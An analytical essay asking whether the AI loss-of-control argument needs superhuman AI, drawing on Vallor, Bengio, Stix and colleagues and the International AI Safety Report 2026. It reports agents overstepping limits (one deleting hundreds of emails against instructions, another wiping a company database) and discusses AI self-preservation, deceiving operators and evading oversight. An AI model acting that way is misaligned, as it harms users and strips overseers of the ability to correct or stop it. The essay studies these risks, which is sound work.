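# Does the loss-of-control argument for AI catastrophe need the idea of superhuman AI?

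## The dispute and the argument at issue

The loss-of-control argument holds that people may become unable to stop or correct artificial intelligence (AI) systems in time, with catastrophic results. Much of the discussion concerns AI that surpasses people, which some writers call "superhuman". Others speak of "superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive domains. Writers disagree about whether the argument depends on AI of either kind. If it does, its force depends on a forecast of how capable AI will become. Otherwise, some form of the argument may already apply to systems in use today.

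### The exchange between Vallor and Bengio

In September 2023, Shannon Vallor and Yoshua Bengio both spoke at a machine learning conference. Vallor is a philosopher who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh. Bengio is a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who had begun to warn lawmakers and the public about losing control to superhuman AI. Vallor spoke first and criticised that kind of language, which Bengio then used heavily in his talk. In her May 2024 Noema essay, *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor recalls asking him why people keep hearing about superhuman AI when the available products are so far from what a human being is. She also asked how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster.

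By Vallor's account, Bengio interrupted her to ask whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the computations that a brain performs. Vallor considers computational theories of the mind mistaken or incomplete, but she accepts that serious researchers hold them, and this part of the reply did not surprise her. She was surprised that he at first refused to grant that human intelligence includes a great deal that current AI tools lack. Later in the session he asked to return to her question, and he seemed to her to be looking for common ground.

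This account comes only from Vallor, who does not name the conference. Bengio does not appear to have published his own. The reply she reports does fit what he wrote three months earlier in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where he claimed a scientific consensus that brains are biological machines and saw no evidence that machines at least as intelligent as people are impossible. But he also wrote there that an AI need not surpass people on every task to be a potential threat, although greater intelligence over more domains increases the risk. Their positions are therefore closer than the exchange suggests.

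In her essay, Vallor agrees with Bengio that it is dangerous to embed powerful but unpredictable and unreliable AI in defence systems and critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, transport, finance and communications, whose failure endangers life or the economy). She also agrees that governing such AI is urgent. But she objects that calling AI superhuman "is not a necessary part of making those arguments".

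Two months after the conference, Vallor told a US Senate committee that many of the "existential risks" attributed to AI are "wildly exaggerated and scientifically unsound" (*Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, 2023). She also disagreed with Yann LeCun of Meta, who had concluded that current AI tools pose no grave threat because they are unlikely to lead to human-level intelligence. Vallor considers the threat real and attributes it mainly to weakened democratic institutions. She argued that people are able to govern AI but currently lack the political will.

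The danger Vallor accepts comes from unreliable machines and from institutions that fail to govern them. Bengio's chief worry in 2023 was instead autonomous systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Even if Vallor is right that the first danger can be explained without the idea of superhuman AI, it doesn't follow that the second can be.

### The argument in four premises

A general form of the argument that covers both dangers has four premises:

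1. **Placement.** People put AI where it can do great harm.
2. **Deviation.** The AI acts otherwise than they intended.
3. **Correction.** People cannot stop or repair this in time.
4. **Severity.** The harm is catastrophic.

If all four are true of the same chain of events, the conclusion follows. The hard part is showing that they can be true together, because evidence for one gives little support to the others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, arguing that each link in a longer chain requires its own evidence. That chain runs from an initial hazard, through its spread and the failure of intervention, to a failure of recovery.

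A minor accident in February 2026 illustrates the first three premises. It involved an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of such actions. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. She could not stop it from her phone, and according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and kill its processes. Dataconomy reports that the agent had deleted more than 200 emails by then.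 It also reports that the agent failed to wait because the volume of mail in the inbox had triggered a technical process that removed her instruction.

Yue had given the agent the power to delete emails (placement), it used that power against her instruction (deviation), and her attempts to stop it remotely failed until the damage was done (correction). The case lacks severity, because the deviation ended as soon as she reached the machine and the loss was a few hundred emails. Anyone arguing from such cases to a catastrophe must explain what the agent would damage instead of an inbox, and why nobody could reach the computer to stop it.

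The severity premise is also ambiguous between catastrophe and existential catastrophe. A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, such as the mass death or severe damage to human rights and democracy that concern Bengio. An existential catastrophe is the narrower case of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on the difference because people may survive and rebuild after even an unprecedented disaster, so anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to show why they would not. Vallor's scepticism in the Senate was about existential risks. Her concession in Noema does not extend to those risks, but the loss-of-control argument would still matter if it established only the risk of a lesser catastrophe.

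Bengio set out his own case somewhat differently in the *FAQ*. He asked readers to put a probability on each of four statements, all on the assumption that regulation does not change:

- **A.** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B.** Given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something with catastrophic consequences.
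- **C.** Given A, someone will instruct such an AI in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D.** Given A, and either B or C, existing defences will protect humanity from catastrophe.

He then approximated the risk as

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent once A is true. Setting every probability at one half gives 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19 per cent.

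Statement C corresponds to the deviation premise, and the failure of D combines correction with severity. Statement B describes misuse, in which the AI does what someone told it to do. The deviation premise is then false, so misuse falls outside the loss-of-control argument, however dangerous it may be. The word "superhuman" appears in statement A, and everything after A is conditional on it, so if P(A) is zero, the whole product is zero. But that follows from how Bengio framed his poll and does not show that a sound argument must begin with A. His own remark that AI could threaten people without surpassing them on every task gives some reason to doubt that it must.

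### Capability, reliability and two kinds of deviation

Capability is what a system can do when it succeeds. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does so, including in unfamiliar conditions. In people the two tend to go together, so we expect a surgeon who can perform a difficult operation to manage an easy one. AI systems often break that expectation. According to a summary by the research institute IISD, the expert panel that Bengio chairs found that leading systems may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. The panel's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical thresholds for reliability. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, or even that it will complete its tasks consistently.

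"Superhuman" ordinarily describes a system's capability, while Vallor's concession is about unreliability. A system may sometimes do a task better than any person and still be too unreliable to run a power station.

Deviation has two sources, misalignment and malfunction. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that differ from those its developers or operators intended. A malfunction is a harmful failure that does not come from a system pursuing a goal of its own. Yue's agent malfunctioned in this sense if the reported cause is right. An AI-generated summary from the incident monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, also describes the incident as a malfunction, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Neither the word "rogue" in that title nor the agent's later apology, in which it admitted violating her instruction, is evidence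 of a motive. Bengio's panel uses "malfunction" more broadly, to cover both reliability failures and loss of control. The narrower sense is more useful for testing Vallor's claim, because people may need quite different means to correct a system that has broken down and one that is pursuing a goal of its own.

### Three versions of the argument

The first version concerns unreliable systems in critical positions. In this version, the deviation is a malfunction, and correction fails because the fault does damage before anyone notices it or appears in too many places at once. According to a summary of the panel's findings on Inside Privacy, a legal blog, agents make timely intervention harder because they act with greater autonomy. The panel itself points to the small number of AI models that underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one of those models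 can spread to every application built on it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component.

Vallor's concession applies to this version, which Bengio may not count as a loss of control. In the *FAQ* he wrote that specialised AI systems can make mistakes but people are unlikely to lose control over them. The dispute therefore depends a good deal on whether a mistake that nobody can repair in time counts as a loss of control.

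In the second version, systems work against their operators. The deviation is now misalignment, and correction fails at least partly because the system acts to prevent it. The system does not need to hate people to do this. Bengio gives the standard reasoning that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, since a system cannot achieve its goal once someone has switched it off. Acquiring power and knowledge is useful in the same way. Self-preservation could thus emerge as a subgoal without anyone having programmed it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this reasoning only conditionally. They argue that whether a system behaves this way depends on its design and the constraints around it, and that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. This version is the closest to Bengio's statement C. Because it sets a system against the people who are supposed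 to supervise it, it is natural to compare their abilities.

The third version, gradual dependence, may involve no dramatic failure. People hand over one decision after another to AI, usually for sensible reasons, until they no longer have the skills, institutions or bargaining power to take the decisions back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an influential account of this process by Kulveit and colleagues, in which the economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences because the incentives that tied them to people have weakened. The four premises fit this version less neatly. Placement takes years, and each system may do exactly what its owner asked, so the deviation is in the overall direction of the arrangement. Correction fails because stopping has become too disruptive. Bengio makes a related point about unplugging a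 dangerous AI: some people will depend on its services and may resist the attempt.

Real events could combine the three. For instance, a hospital that has come to depend on an AI model will find it harder to withdraw the model after a malfunction.

### The question to be tested

Several writers deny that loss of control requires the most advanced AI imaginable. Chin and colleagues define control broadly, as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They conclude that people can lose varying degrees of it through AI "far below the level of superintelligence", and that this can happen without any AI gaining control. Sienicki and Sienicki write that control may be inadequate even where AI does not surpass people in all cognitive domains. Even if the AI falls far short of superintelligence, though, the argument might still require it to beat people at something, such as finding flaws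 in software, deceiving an auditor or acting quickly. Yue's agent deleted emails faster than she could get to her computer, but a ten-line script would also be that fast.

The question is which premise, in which version of the argument, needs AI to be better than people, and at what. One way to test a premise is to suppose that the AI is no better than people at the task in question and see whether the premise is still plausible. Greater capability may make a catastrophe more likely or more severe, as Bengio says it does, without being necessary to the argument.

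Whether the argument needs superhuman AI is a separate question from whether "superhuman" is a wise word to use. Vallor believes the word does harm because it devalues human abilities that AI lacks. She could be right even if one version of the argument requires AI that outperforms people, since its defenders could name the abilities they mean instead. And if no version requires such AI, the word might still help lawmakers and the public grasp a danger they would otherwise overlook, in which case she could be wrong.

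## What "superhuman" means

Writers on AI use "superhuman" and its near-synonyms in at least six senses. Five concern what an AI system can do, and they differ in how many tasks it must do well and whom it must beat. The sixth, Vallor's, concerns what kind of thing the system is. A premise of the loss-of-control argument might need AI to be superhuman in only one of these senses.

### Better at what, and than whom

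In the narrowest sense, a system is superhuman at a task if it performs that task better than the best people do. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) includes this sense in a scale that rates a system's performance separately from its generality, which is either narrow or general. The paper describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. Examples of narrow superhuman AI are the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional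 structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists.

Researchers can disagree about whether a system is superhuman even at a single task. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as Exceptional. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as superhuman, although Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind worked on both papers. Morris and colleagues' scale also lists calculator software under "No AI", even though it does arithmetic faster and more accurately than anyone alive.

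Bengio's definition in the *FAQ* requires much more, because a superhuman AI must outperform people on a vast array of tasks. "Broadly superhuman" is a clearer name for this sense. Vallor finds the definition vague, with some reason, since it doesn't specify what counts as a task, how many tasks make a vast array, or whether the AI has to beat experts or only average people. Morris and colleagues expect that a general system would have to pass a very high proportion of tasks at a given level, though probably not all of them, but they also leave the proportion and the list of tasks open. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system masters, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports.

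*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a stricter definition, based on game theory. An AGI is superhuman by this definition if, over a given set of games, it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game, never does worse than that player in any game, and never uses a strategy that experts judge to be below average. Bengio's definition requires a system to outperform humans in many areas but allows it to be weak in others, so a model that excels at mathematics but fails at simple puzzles could meet his definition and not this one.

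OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans". A newer statement of the company's principles gives AGI less weight, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Morris and colleagues like the charter's definition because it could be measured and doesn't depend on how a system works inside. They also point out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. The definition also leaves out some abilities that matter to an argument about danger. Concealing a fault from a safety inspector is not economically valuable work, but a system that did it well could be very dangerous.

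Superintelligence sets a higher bar than any of these. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces the philosopher Nick Bostrom's tentative definition, under which a superintelligence performs far better than people at cognitive work in nearly every field that matters. Other writers don't require such a wide margin. Morris and colleagues, for example, define artificial superintelligence as general AI that outperforms everyone at most cognitive tasks, even if only slightly.

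All of these definitions compare an AI system with individual people, whereas Genewein and colleagues compare it with organisations. They define a superintelligence as a system that exceeds, on virtually all tasks, the best performance that a large, well-coordinated group of experts drawn from the whole world could hypothetically achieve. Their example is tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify a date because people who could use any technology might first build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem, in which case nothing could ever outperform them.

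This comparison is the most demanding, and in one respect the most relevant to control. The people who would have to stop a dangerous AI system work for companies and governments, which can draw on more knowledge than any one employee has. But real organisations are seldom as well coordinated as the imaginary one, so an AI system could defeat their attempts to stop it even if it were far from superintelligent in this sense.

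### Vallor's argument from the meaning of the word

In her Noema essay, Vallor takes "superhuman" to mean "human, but more so". Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To be superhuman is to have human powers to a greater degree than people have them, or to have them together with powers that people lack.
2. So a thing that lacks fundamental human qualities is not superhuman, however well it performs.
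3. Today's AI systems lack those qualities. They are not conscious, feel nothing and have no sense of their place in the world.
4. So today's AI systems are not superhuman.
5. People who call them superhuman anyway imply that the missing qualities are not an important part of being human.

Vallor supports the second step by pointing to how people speak. Cheetahs and aeroplanes travel faster than anyone has ever run, yet nobody talks about "superhuman cheetahs" or "superhuman airplanes". Superman is superhuman, but flying and lifting heavy things cannot be the reason, because a rocket can fly and a forklift can lift. A long list of such feats would not be enough either. She thinks he is superhuman because he loves, grieves, hopes and doubts as people do, only more intensely.

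Vallor's other example is Colossus, the British wartime computer that she describes as the first to crack a code faster than people could. If beating people at computation were enough to make a machine superhuman, she argues, there would have been silicon superhumans since the Second World War. She anticipates the reply that Colossus could do only one thing, whereas Bengio means a vast array of tasks. That reply, she says, assumes that a human being is nothing more than a versatile machine for completing tasks.

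These examples are not enough to support the argument. Although "superhuman cheetah" sounds odd, we can naturally say that a cheetah runs at superhuman speed, because English allows the word to describe a performance without describing the performer. Vallor herself uses the word this way when she distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from *being* superhuman. This use is already established in chess. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* notes that people now widely accept many top chess engines as superhuman, and presumably few of those people think the engines can feel grief.

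The same reasoning applies to Colossus. It was superhuman at one task, and saying so has no alarming implications. Extending the claim to a vast array of tasks doesn't commit anyone to a theory of what people are. A haulage company can say that its lorries carry more than any porter without believing that porters exist only to carry things. Bengio introduces his definition as a convention for the discussion that follows, so it could be misleading but not false.

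Vallor has better grounds for complaint when a writer moves from describing what a system can do to describing what it is. Bengio invites this confusion when he describes future systems as "entities that are smarter than humans and that have their own goals", since a reader may easily picture something like a cleverer person. Whether audiences do picture this, and with what effect, is a question about public debate rather than the meaning of "superhuman".

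The third step is also open to dispute. In an interview with Nautilus, Vallor said that thinking without experience is like water without the hydrogen. The same article quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that people understand language in much the same way as large language models do. Vallor told the magazine that she does not object in principle to machine minds but doesn't believe that anyone is building them now. If someone did build one, it might count as superhuman under her own definition.

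### Does danger depend on more than performance?

About a year after the *FAQ*, Bengio addressed the objection that AI cannot have "true" intelligence in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He grants the objection if "true" means intelligent in the way people are, since machines process information differently. But he considers it a distraction in a discussion of catastrophic risk. For him, the relevant questions are what the AI can achieve and what goals it has, and its consciousness need not bear on either.

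Vallor's cheetah example supports his case, because a cheetah's speed is dangerous to someone running from it even though the cheetah lacks the deeper qualities of a human being. But the example also supports her narrower claim about the word "superhuman", because comparing the two speeds is enough to explain the danger.

A system's danger depends on where it is deployed as well as how well it performs, and perhaps also on the qualities it lacks. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Vallor gives the lack of something like moral intelligence as a reason to withhold the word "superhuman", but in this case that lack is a reason to worry more about the machine.

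In the *FAQ*, Bengio distinguishes superhuman AI from "superdangerous" AI, a superhuman AI that would pose a significant threat to humanity if it had goals whose execution could be catastrophic. The skills he lists as making an AI superdangerous include strategic reasoning, persuasion and manipulation, developing new technologies, and hacking. The loss-of-control argument therefore depends more on which superhuman skills an AI has than on how many. A system that surpassed people at a thousand other tasks, such as translating poetry or identifying birds, would be broadly superhuman but not superdangerous.

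His remark that an AI could threaten people without surpassing them on every task rules out only a requirement of complete superiority. It is consistent with his own definition, because an AI can be worse than people at some tasks and still beat them at a vast array of others. Elsewhere in the *FAQ*, he goes further and says that even a virus, the least intelligent entity, could destroy humanity. That is true, so catastrophe in general does not require intelligence. But a virus is dangerous because it replicates inside human bodies, so the example does not settle whether software could cause a catastrophe without intelligence.

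In his later essay, Bengio concedes that an AI would only have to *match* the top human abilities in AI research to open the way to existential risk. A developer who had trained one such system could run hundreds of thousands of copies without pause, and they might then produce much more capable successors within months. The copies' advantage over human researchers would come from their number and endurance. Genewein and colleagues mention other advantages of digital systems, such as speed, the size of working memory and the ability to share experience between copies. Bengio's argument still involves superintelligence, because he fears the successors, but it starts from a system whose individual copies are no better at research than the best humans.

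It also matters which humans the AI is compared with. Morris and colleagues expect many concerns about existential risk to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels of general AI. Exceptional AI only has to reach the 99th percentile, so these concerns can arise before AI outperforms everyone. Their example is an AI that outperforms *its human operators* on a broad range of tasks and might deceive them. Those operators may be far from the best in the world at detecting deception. Morris and colleagues associate the lower levels with a different risk, that AI will carry out tasks incorrectly, and they expect that more capable systems would probably reduce it. This risk is close to the unreliability that worries Vallor.

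### Power in place of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), question whether comparisons of intelligence are useful. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts and split them into capability and power. They regard power, the ability to modify one's environment, as the property that determines AI's effects.

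Narayanan and Kapoor argue from history that people have gained enormous power over their surroundings with little change in their biology, because they use tools and build on one another's knowledge. They see AI as another such tool, so they think the right comparison is between AI and people using AI. They find no useful sense of "intelligent" in which AI is the more intelligent of the two. They expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing AI systems.

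The deletion of Yue's emails illustrates the distinction between capability and power. Her agent could delete them because she had connected it to her inbox, and a far more capable model without that connection could not have done so. The distinction is also useful to engineers and regulators, who can limit a system's permissions without knowing how intelligent it is.

But the comparison with people who use AI assumes that the AI is working for them. If a system is acting against its operators, they can't count its abilities among their own. They would have to rely on other tools that they have good reason to trust, perhaps including other AI systems. Genewein and colleagues also consider defining superintelligence as AI that performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. People using such a system would have virtually no advantage over the system alone.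 Genewein and colleagues set this definition aside for their own purposes, partly because it may set a very high bar, and no existing system comes near it.

Capability can also lead to power. Bengio points out that an AI without a robot body could still act in the physical world by persuading or paying people to act for it. This route would be less worrying if AI were no better at persuasion than trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They predict the same for forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They think people are hopelessly outmatched, as they are in chess, at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many others, they argue, much of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability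 of events, and people already perform close to the limit. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, singles out the predictions about persuasion and forecasting as testable.

A test of these predictions has to measure whether an AI can get people to act against their interests. Beating trained speakers in a debate does not show this. Raising more money than professional fundraisers comes closer, because donors give up money, but people who support a cause may be glad to have given. A better test would be whether the AI can persuade someone to hand over a password or ignore a safety rule.

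The prediction about forecasting concerns geopolitical events and gives special weight to teams of trained people with tools. An AI could win a forecasting tournament on many subjects, partly by luck, and still lose to such a team on elections. But repeated wins would make it harder to argue that people already forecast nearly as well as possible.

### Current models, judged by each sense

AI models are much better at some tasks than at others, so they can be much closer to superhuman in one sense than in another. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models "Competent" at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code. They rated the models only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics, which means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.

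Mathematics has since become a strength. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI systems that includes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a formal language that lets a computer check the proofs. But they expect that any particular system's abilities may remain uneven compared with people's, so successes in one field are little evidence of ability in others.

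Even within one field, a high score may not show how a model compares with the best people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, says that existing tests generally lack robust comparisons with human performance. Tests of models also provide little information about the products built on them. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products.

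| Sense | What the AI must do | Do current models qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at a task | Beat the best people at one specified task | Yes, for some tasks |
| Broadly superhuman (Bengio) | Beat people on a vast array of tasks | Arguable |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Work with high autonomy and beat people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Greatly exceed people in nearly all domains | No |
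| Better than people acting together (Genewein and colleagues) | Beat large groups of coordinated experts on virtually all tasks | No |
| "Human, but more so" (Vallor) | Have human qualities and powers to a greater degree | No, if they have no experience |

The first row doesn't depend on the mathematics. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's language models can read several books in seconds, which no human can do. They regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level AGI.

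It is least clear whether current AI is superhuman under Bengio's definition. Genewein and colleagues collect many feats from recent AI work. For example, AI systems have translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and have found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could give a user unauthorised privileges. But several systems achieved these feats, and Bengio's definition applies to one system. Even for a single model, nobody has said how many such tasks make up a vast array.

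Current models do not meet the higher senses of "superhuman" because they lack breadth. Morris and colleagues say that a tester can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But such a weakness may lie in the software around the model. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory and perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. A developer might remove this kind of weakness by improving the interface, without training a new model. Anyone relying on that weakness to keep the system under control would have to check for it again after every such change.

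## What counts as losing control

Whether the loss-of-control argument needs superhuman AI depends partly on what "loss of control" means. Some definitions cover only very capable machines, so the argument needs such machines by definition. Others cover any AI system that disobeys its instructions, which existing software can do. Either side could win the dispute over Vallor's claim by choosing a convenient definition, but that would not change how dangerous any system is.

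### How much ability the definitions require

Writing for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. The definitions differ on whether people can regain control once they have lost it, whether losing oversight is enough, and how capable the AI has to be.

The American company Gladstone AI, in its 2024 action plan, defined loss of control as a failure in which a future system could become "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Under this definition, the system must escape because of its great ability, so a mediocre system that got out through an unlocked account would not qualify. Other writers in the review tie the risk to AI that is more intelligent than people, or to superintelligence.

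The computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". How much ability is sufficient depends on the obstacles the machine faces. Getting past one distracted administrator takes less ability than getting past a team of security engineers, so a machine could be sufficiently capable without surpassing the best people, or even average ones. But the phrase is of little use for predicting which machines would cause a loss of control, because any machine that did would count as sufficiently capable.

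A bill introduced in 2025 by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control by a list of behaviours, including acting contrary to instructions, going beyond the intended scope, changing safety constraints without authorisation and subverting shutdown. The last item is unpredictable behaviour that is "harmful to humanity", and it is unclear whether the harm condition applies to the whole list. If it applies only to the last item, the definition covers the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails and any chatbot that answered in French after a user told it to write in English.

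The research organisation RAND also specifies no level of ability. Its definition covers situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. "General-purpose" is still a requirement about what the AI can do, so a program that only balances the load on a power grid could not cause a loss of control in RAND's sense, however much damage it did. This matters to Vallor's claim because some of the AI in critical infrastructure may be specialised.

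The definitions also cover different parts of the four-premise argument. Hawley and Blumenthal mostly describe deviation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is closer to the correction premise, since it refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A 2025 statement signed by experts in Shanghai adds severity, describing systems outside anyone's control that pose catastrophic and existential risks. A writer who switches between these definitions can make the argument look stronger than it is. Readers may agree that people have already lost control of AI in the senators' sense, and then be asked to accept that a catastrophe is under way.

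### Three degrees and two triggers

Stix and colleagues tried to reduce the confusion by ranking cases on two scales. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both preventing the AI from doing anything more and halting the damage it has already set in motion. They then distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain.
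- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Their "deviation" is much narrower than the deviation premise, which also covers AI that causes a catastrophe. They draw the line between "deviation" and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. The figure comes from a threshold that the US government used in 2011 to identify cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

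Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see which degree of loss of control researchers usually mean. They found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict. They infer that "loss of control" does not refer to the incidents that already happen, such as when a coding agent wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing.

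That inference is weak because they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about the future of AI seldom describe small accidents. The threshold is easier to defend as a choice about how to use the term. Stix and colleagues worry that if people call every mishap a loss of control, others will stop listening.

None of the three degrees is defined by the system's ability, so a weak system in a powerful position could, in principle, cause a bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues do include ability when they explain how a loss of control would come about. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has, or could obtain, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. The trigger can then be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which the system stops working as intended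 without being misaligned.

Stix and colleagues take their example of a pure malfunction from the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When a user asked what a string of characters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare that the model had never learned to use it. The mistake was harmless but surprising, and Stix and colleagues argue that such surprises would remain possible even if researchers solved misalignment.

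This supports Vallor, since a pure malfunction requires no hostile or scheming machine. Stix and colleagues do assume a highly advanced system, partly because they expect companies and governments to give AI wider access as it becomes more useful. That reason has little to do with outwitting people. Capability would then help to explain placement, the first premise, but an operator who overestimated a mediocre system could give it the same access.

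They then argue that once society is in a state of vulnerability, loss of control is likely sooner or later. They don't estimate how likely, and the GPT example shows why an estimate would be useful. Most malfunctions are trivial, so even if some malfunction is almost certain over a system's lifetime, it doesn't follow that a catastrophic malfunction is almost certain.

### Reliability and loss of control under separate headings

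The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) discusses reliability failures and loss of control separately. Reliability failures include invented legal citations, faulty code, wrong medical advice and errors that spread from one agent to another. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". An earlier definition said that there was no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues had pointed out that this left it unclear whether cases where recovery was very difficult would count as loss of control, and under the newer wording they do.

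Bengio and colleagues say that three things have to be present for a loss of control in this sense:

1. The AI has capabilities that could undermine human control.
2. It tends to use them in that way.
3. People deploy it where it has the opportunity.

The capabilities they list are an AI system's abilities to act autonomously, deceive people, infer what people believe, recognise its own situation (including when someone is testing it), evade oversight, persuade people, and copy itself. In February 2026 they judged that current systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgement predates the agent incidents that developers disclosed between May and September 2026. Bouke (2026) reports in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* that a United Nations scientific panel treated the largest of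 these incidents as an early warning.

By this classification, the danger Vallor accepts is mainly a reliability problem. Her claim that people can argue for it without the idea of superhuman AI still stands, but a critic could now say that she is not discussing loss of control. That would require a set of abilities that no system had at the necessary level, at least in early 2026.

The critic would be right that the two dangers need separate evidence. As AI improves, one may shrink while the other grows. Bengio and colleagues report that systems had generally become more reliable over the previous year, but also more capable of planning and of undermining oversight. A record of fewer mistakes is therefore little evidence that systems won't work against their operators.

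But the classification does not show that loss of control requires superhuman AI. Bengio and colleagues define the seven capabilities by what a system does, without comparing it with people. Deception, for example, is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which ordinary fraudsters also do. Experts do not agree on which combination of these capabilities would be enough for loss of control, or at what level. The system might have to be better than people at some of them, but that claim needs a separate argument.

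The classification also does not make unreliable AI any less dangerous. If a faulty model disrupts hospitals across a continent and nobody can repair it in time to prevent mass deaths, all four premises are true. Calling this a reliability failure does not answer the argument.

The report's loss-of-control section also covers only *active* cases, in which AI systems undermine human control. *Passive* cases, which resemble gradual dependence, can arise because people trust a system too much, or because its decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee properly. Bengio and colleagues discuss similar scenarios in a section on human autonomy, and so spread the three versions of the loss-of-control argument over three parts of the report.

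*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) begins with a broader definition, that developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This includes AI that is unpredictable but has no goal. The review covers only evidence about power-seeking AI, however, so it cannot count against the version of the argument that concerns unreliable systems. The definition is also too broad, because it includes some systems that people can still control. For example, a chess player cannot predict the moves of a strong chess program, but she can close the program.

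### Speed, and control as an arrangement

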